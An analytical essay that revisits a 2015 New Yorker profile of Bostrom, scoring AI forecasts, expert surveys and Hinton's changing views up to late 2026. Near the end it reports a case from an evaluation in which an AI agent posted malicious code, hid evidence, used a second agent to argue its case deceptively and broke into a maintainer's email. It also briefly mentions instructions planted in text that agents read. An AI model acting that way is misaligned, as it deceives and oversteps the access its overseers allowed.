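When Khatchadourian asked about the result, Poggio replied that the program merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he was wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" The question is fair, but his forecast was about the ability to describe an image, which can be checked without a theory of understanding. Whether the clumsy captions of 2014 were good enough is debatable, but programs passed any reasonable standard long before 2034, and Poggio's forecast is the clearest failure in the article.

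Poggio's reasons for doubting a sudden superintelligence were better than his forecast. *Is Research in Intelligence an Existential Risk?* (Poggio, 2014), published a month after Google's announcement, argues that intelligence is many problems, "not one but many Nobel prizes", and that nobody is likely to solve them all at once. Poggio saw little reason to fear a superhuman machine appearing overnight, but he thought the technologies would be powerful and potentially dangerous. His argument resembles Mitchell's first possibility and is weaker now that one method has worked on so many of the problems.

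### The poll behind "2050"

According to the article, the median response in Bostrom's poll gave a fifty-fifty chance of human-level AI by 2050. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

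| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

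The overall median was 2040. The article's figure of 2050 matches the median for the Greek researchers and for the 29 highly cited ones. It is probably the better figure to quote, because 42% of all replies came from people at the conferences on general intelligence, who were already committed to building such machines.

The response rate of 31% is a serious weakness. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, but only three then answered, too few to tell. The invitation also said that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*, which probably discouraged people who thought the subject silly. The medians exclude answers of "never", which 16.5% of respondents gave to the 90% question. Müller and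 Bostrom wanted to measure opinion and warned against treating the results as well-founded predictions.

The poll began only weeks after Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest, too early to reflect the change in mood that followed deep learning, although Khatchadourian mentions it as if it did. The respondents also did not foresee how important deep learning would become. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks. Faster hardware and large datasets, the other ingredients of deep learning, were chosen by 37% and 36%.

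Later surveys give little reason to trust any one median. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, machine-learning researchers who answered a very similar question in 2016 gave a median of 2057. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and arrived at 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their previous survey, a year earlier, had arrived at 2060.

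### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's poll and ran his own, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). In March 2016 AAAI, the field's professional association, sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September and concluded that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

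Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. He had called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the people who chose that answer were not worried. Russell had chosen it himself. By Etzioni's logic, they added, people should ignore climate change. Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad.

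They were right about this. Etzioni's multiple-choice format was also flawed because a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have had to choose "more than 25 years". But Dafoe and Russell overstated the agreement when they called the two surveys "entirely consistent". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would never come, a large minority that can't be seen in Bostrom's medians.

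On November 2, 2016, Etzioni replied below Dafoe and Russell's article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his survey as "unique data" but did not explain how a question about dates could measure opinion about danger. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

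### The forecasts in December 2026

Ten years later, time has settled only a few of them.

| Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Feigenbaum, 2015: human-level AI is "eons away" | Too vague to score, but very hard to defend |
| Etzioni, 2015: nothing "remotely like A.I." in five to ten years | Right about human-level AI; wrong if "remotely like" means anything |
| Ng, 2015: evil AI is perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away | Not yet due |
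| Poggio, 2014: at least twenty years before machines describe images | Wrong |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13: 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | The first date passed without such a machine, as a 10% chance would suggest; the others are open |
| Sutton, 2015: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Open |
| Hinton, 2015: "No sooner than 2070" | Open, but Hinton has abandoned it |
| AAAI fellows, 2016: no superintelligence within ten years | Right; the ten years ended in March |

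The open forecasts are hard to score mainly because of the term "human-level". In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet the best AI systems still fail at most ordinary freelance jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude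 Mythos 5.2*.

Human-level AI has not arrived by the definition in Bostrom's poll, because "most human professions" includes nursing and plumbing as well as programming. Someone who defines it as a machine that can converse like a person could reasonably say it arrived years ago. Neither Sutton nor Hinton specified a test, so by 2030 people may well disagree about whether Sutton's first date was met.

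Experts still give distant dates for demanding milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The experts' date matches the article's 2050, but opinion may still have changed, because the new question leaves out physical work and sets a much higher standard for other work.

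These dates may be too late. The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026; models reached 94% by September. But errors in short-term forecasts of benchmarks and revenue may not carry over to forecasts of a milestone that covers every office job. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Toby Ord still thought that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

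### Etzioni's warning signs

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of arguing about dates. He wrote an article proposing four "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. The LessWrong forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces it with a critic's comments. In an October 2020 interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he said that if the signs did not appear, human-level AI remained "decades, maybe even centuries out."

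One sign was a substantive conversation with a program like Alexa. Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa had no answer. Chatbots now handle such questions easily, so this sign has clearly appeared.

Another was driving at a human level. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found fewer injury-causing crashes. But Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has chosen and mapped, so Etzioni could fairly say they don't yet match a person who can drive almost anywhere.

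He also named AI doctors as a sign, and specified that reading scans would not count. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), actors playing patients consulted either a Google program or primary-care doctors by text. Specialists rated the program higher on most measures, including diagnosis. The program did not examine anyone or take responsibility for real patients, so this sign has only partly appeared.

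Etzioni considered a program that formulates its own learning problems the most interesting sign. He thought people did nearly everything in machine learning, much as penguins catch and chew fish for their chicks. In 2020, even the critic agreed that such a program probably wouldn't appear within ten years. AI agents now design and run machine-learning experiments at the leading companies, though people still set the research priorities.

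Etzioni promised "ample time" to design off-switches once one of his canaries, or warning signs, had appeared. The critic objected that the signs were supposed to show that human-level AI was near, which contradicted this promise, and that preparing might take many years. The objection looks stronger now that one sign has appeared and the other three have partly appeared within a few years of each other.

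### Wrong about dates, wrong about danger

Ng and Etzioni argued that human-level AI was so far away that nobody could usefully work on its dangers. Rapid progress has badly damaged that argument, but it has not shown that human-level AI will be dangerous. A sceptic could be wrong by decades about when it will arrive and still be right that people will control it.

Sutton and Russell show how little a researcher's alarm about AI depends on how soon they expect it. Sutton gave a substantial chance of human-level AI by 2030 but has never shared the alarm. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he opposes centralised control based on fear or safety and wants people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Russell was alarmed even though he expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

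Sutton also thinks that today's leading method is the wrong one. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his case that language models can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new design that learns continually from experience. In a May 2026 lecture at M.I.T., which The Tech (2026) covered, he proposed one called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets itself smaller problems and builds its own model of the world while it runs. If he is right, recent progress is weaker evidence about his 2030 date than it seems. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that language models can achieve a great deal without such a design.

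Etzioni has shifted his argument from dates to the nature of the technology. "These are still tools," he told GeekWire (2026), adding that reliable AI was "still a ways off", because an agent might save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He had co-founded Vercept, whose agents operate a person's computer by reading the screen and finding the buttons. He also called a social network for such agents a "security nightmare", since strangers could plant instructions in the text that the agents read and make them do things their owners don't want.

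Lanier made a similar argument in his 2023 New Yorker article *There Is No A.I.* He urged people to treat the technology as a tool, not a creature, but accepted that they could still design or use it badly enough to cause human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction.

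## Hinton's "too sweet" remark, the article's reception and later press coverage

Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, appears only briefly in the article. Khatchadourian overheard him talking to Bostrom as the Royal Society conference wound down in May 2015, and then asked Hinton one question. Hinton admitted during the exchange that he expected AI to do harm and was working on it anyway.

### The conversation in London

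Hinton told Bostrom, in a crowd of researchers, that he did not expect human-level AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom had complained from the stage that day about people who thought the control problem was hopeless, so Hinton was probably putting himself among them. Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would "use it to terrorize people", and he believed that agencies such as the N.S.A. were already trying to abuse similar technology.

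Bostrom then asked Hinton why he was doing the research. With an awkward smile, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

As the scientists went for refreshments, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because of "biological hardwiring", but there was no good record of "less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He seemed about to elaborate when another scientist called everyone over for drinks.

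Hinton had described two different dangers. A government can use AI to terrorise people only if the AI obeys it, but an AI that nobody can control would threaten the government too. He did not predict extinction in either case, and "hopeless" does not imply that he did.

Hinton's argument about control is an analogy, and the exception he allowed, that babies can control their mothers, weakens it. Mothers give in to babies because evolution made them care, so the more intelligent party's goals matter as well as its intelligence. For machines, this leads back to the control problem of whether engineers can give them the right goals. In August 2025, Hinton turned the exception into a proposal, telling a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, though CNN reported that he did not know how they could do it.

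The "too sweet" remark is fairly good evidence about Hinton's motives. He made it in front of colleagues, it made him look bad, and he could have given a more respectable answer. Still, it was a quick reply at the end of a long day. He also thought the machines in question were at least 55 years off, when he would be over 120, and it is easier to go on with dangerous work when the danger is that remote.

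Hinton's remark supports Bostrom's earlier prediction that people would build superintelligent machines even without a guarantee of safety, and it adds scientists' curiosity to the motives Bostrom had named. Hinton was also a counterexample to the idea that worried researchers would stop. The remark is not evidence about the size of the risk, since a scientist can follow his curiosity whether or not his fears are justified.

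### Oppenheimer's words

The reporter, Khatchadourian, made the comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, hearing in "sweet" an echo of what Oppenheimer "famously said of the bomb". He quotes Oppenheimer's words accurately. They come from Oppenheimer's testimony at his security clearance hearing in April 1954, when he was talking about the hydrogen bomb.

In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the American government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by the time he testified. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

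He was therefore explaining how a good design had weakened objections, including his own. Hinton's case is similar in that his worries about misuse had not stopped his work either. The comparison is otherwise loose, because the scientists at Los Alamos were building a weapon for a government at war, while Hinton was developing a general method with many harmless uses.

Hinton may well have meant to echo Oppenheimer. In May 2023 Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but no longer did. Metz did not say when the habit began, so Hinton could have picked it up after the New Yorker article appeared. More likely, he was already giving this answer regularly and gave Bostrom a version of it.

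### From 2070 to "a couple of years"

Metz reported that Hinton had left Google, and Hinton said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told Metz that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", which fits the date he gave in London. He had changed his mind the year before, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. He still thought these systems were inferior to the brain in some ways, but suspected that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better" than what went on in the brain.

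In lectures that year, Hinton gave a more specific reason. Identical copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then share the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what the others learned. People have to share knowledge through language, which is far slower. This is a serious argument that machines could overtake brains, but it doesn't show when they would.

Hinton now estimates that people have very little time to prepare for AI. In an October 2026 Guardian interview, quoted in Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), he said that people were creating "alien beings" and had "only a couple of years" to adapt. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* ("Hinton's Latest Interview", 2026), a Chinese account of a podcast from the week before, reports a similar figure of one or two years to prepare regulation and safety tests.

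Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Huang also called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

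Huang exaggerated, but Hinton's predictions about timing have been poor. He has abandoned 2070 as too late. In 2016 he predicted too early, telling an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. His "couple of years" deserves some caution. The bus comparison is sound if the chance is about 10%, but no calculation or record of past cases yields that number, or one near zero.

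### The lectures in Toronto

Hinton hosted three evenings of public talks from November 9 to 11, 2026. The AI Safety Foundation's page *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* advertised Paul Christiano as the lecturer. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covered the lectures for Forbes Australia under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". The figure comes from Christiano. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him saying at the start of the first lecture that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

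Hinton repeated the argument about control that he had made in London. He told the audience that nature has few examples of the less intelligent party being in charge, and compared humans supervising a more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He has held this belief for at least eleven years, so chatbots did not cause it, though they changed his view of how soon it would matter.

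Field also reports Hinton as saying that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. That is hard to reconcile with his telling Bostrom that he was in the hopeless camp. Hinton may have been describing the general mood of his discipline, and Field was paraphrasing him. But the 2015 article is better evidence of what he thought then, because it recorded his views at the time.

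Christiano cited an actual case, which Hinton had lacked in 2015. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions. It also set up a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

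To do this, the agent had to be persistent, willing to deceive, and pursuing a goal that the maintainer was blocking, but it did not have to be more intelligent than the maintainer. The case therefore only weakly supports Hinton's claim about greater intelligence, but it is better evidence than any analogy with children that human supervision can fail.

### What Hinton now wants done

Hinton, who had nothing to recommend in 2015, now has several proposals. Huxiu reports that he wants companies to prove a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine, and that this idea came up at a closed briefing for American senators. Constantin reports that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures.

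Hinton, who had said in London that he expected political systems to abuse AI, has also asked governments to contain it. On November 13, he and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, briefed European Union leaders at what *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as their first meeting on the subject. The agenda included building up Europe's own AI industry, according to *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (Euronews, 2026). *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports Hinton's warning with the condition "if artificial intelligence cannot be controlled".

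A week later, Kennedy (2026) published *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an interview in which Hinton said there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity and that he wanted to slow its development. He was glad that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was unconvinced by its reason for carrying on, that China might otherwise get there first. He had used similar reasoning himself in 2023, when he told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

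Hinton does not want research to stop, and he still does some. Huxiu reports that he gave OpenAI's GPT a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The work would once have taken about a week.

### Readers of the article

The earliest documented response came from the Future of Life Institute. In a post recommending the article, Conn pointed out that Bostrom was on the institute's scientific advisory board and that the piece quoted "our very own Max Tegmark". Her summary covers Bostrom's life, the Great Filter and the Puerto Rico conference, but it names none of the sceptics and doesn't mention Hinton. A reader who knew the article only from this post would have taken it for a straightforward endorsement of Bostrom.

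A course at the University of Southern California includes the New Yorker article in its readings. The course's copy was printed from the magazine's website in April 2020, when the page was titled "The Philosopher of Doomsday". *the misfit prodigy*, an article about the rise and closure of Bostrom's institute, draws on The New Yorker for its account of the teenage Bostrom reading German philosophy in a forest clearing.

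These uses show that the article lasted as a source on Bostrom's life, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of AI. Its influence would be hard to separate from that of *Superintelligence*, which was already a best-seller with famous admirers when the article came out.

### Doom and reprieve

Khatchadourian complained that the press had caricatured the dispute with headlines that either raised the prospect of doom or dismissed it, citing "Will Super-Intelligent Machines Kill Us All?" and "Artificial Intelligence 'Will Not End Human Race'". The New Yorker did something similar with the subtitle of his own article, a question about whether AI will bring "utopia or destruction". Most of the researchers he interviewed would have rejected that choice.

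Two New Yorker articles from 2024 also used a form of "doom" in their titles. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) covered people who expect machine intelligence to improve humanity and people who fear it will destroy us. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) is named after a University of Chicago course. Galchen writes that the course's founder, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, wanted to do something that felt relevant after a run of discoveries about black holes and gravitational waves.

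In 2015 The New Yorker profiled Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hinton appeared for a few paragraphs near the end. In November 2023 the magazine published Joshua Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a full profile of Hinton. Two months later Hinton spoke by video to the Chicago course, where Galchen found him cheerful and "apparently certain" that everything would go wrong soon. He told the students, "I timed my life perfectly," explaining that he would die before the end, and they laughed.

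This made the subject harder to dismiss, since nobody could call Hinton an outsider to AI. It also encouraged people to defer to him. Kennedy asks why anyone would not listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. But knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with it, and many people with the same expertise disagree with him. Khatchadourian's article conveyed that disagreement better by including several doubtful computer scientists.

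### What the press mostly printed

Systematic counts suggest that doom was never the main theme of AI coverage. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist behind the Asilomar meeting, collected New York Times paragraphs from 1986 to 2016 that mentioned AI. They paid online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was and to mark particular hopes and fears. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009, and optimism outweighed pessimism throughout. Worry about losing control of AI did grow in the later years, as did worry about jobs and ethics.

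The study covers one newspaper and ends a few months after the article appeared, but studies of other outlets had similar findings. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen, looked at 760 articles from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Tsai and Su Yeon Cho, looked at five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that they mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

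All three studies predate ChatGPT, so they cannot describe the coverage of 2026. For the years around the article, they suggest that Khatchadourian was right about the headlines on Bostrom's dispute, but that those headlines were a small part of what people read about AI and the typical story was about a new product.

### Whether one fear drives out another

Some researchers in the article thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various risks.

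Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more. Frightening headlines about the far future therefore do not seem to make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. Years of repeated coverage might have a different effect. People who complain about distraction often also mean research budgets, newspaper space and parliamentary time, where more for one subject can mean less for another even if nobody's feelings change. A survey experiment can't show whether that happens. The results on catastrophe also don't settle Bostrom's opposite fear, that nearer problems would crowd out the long-term ones.
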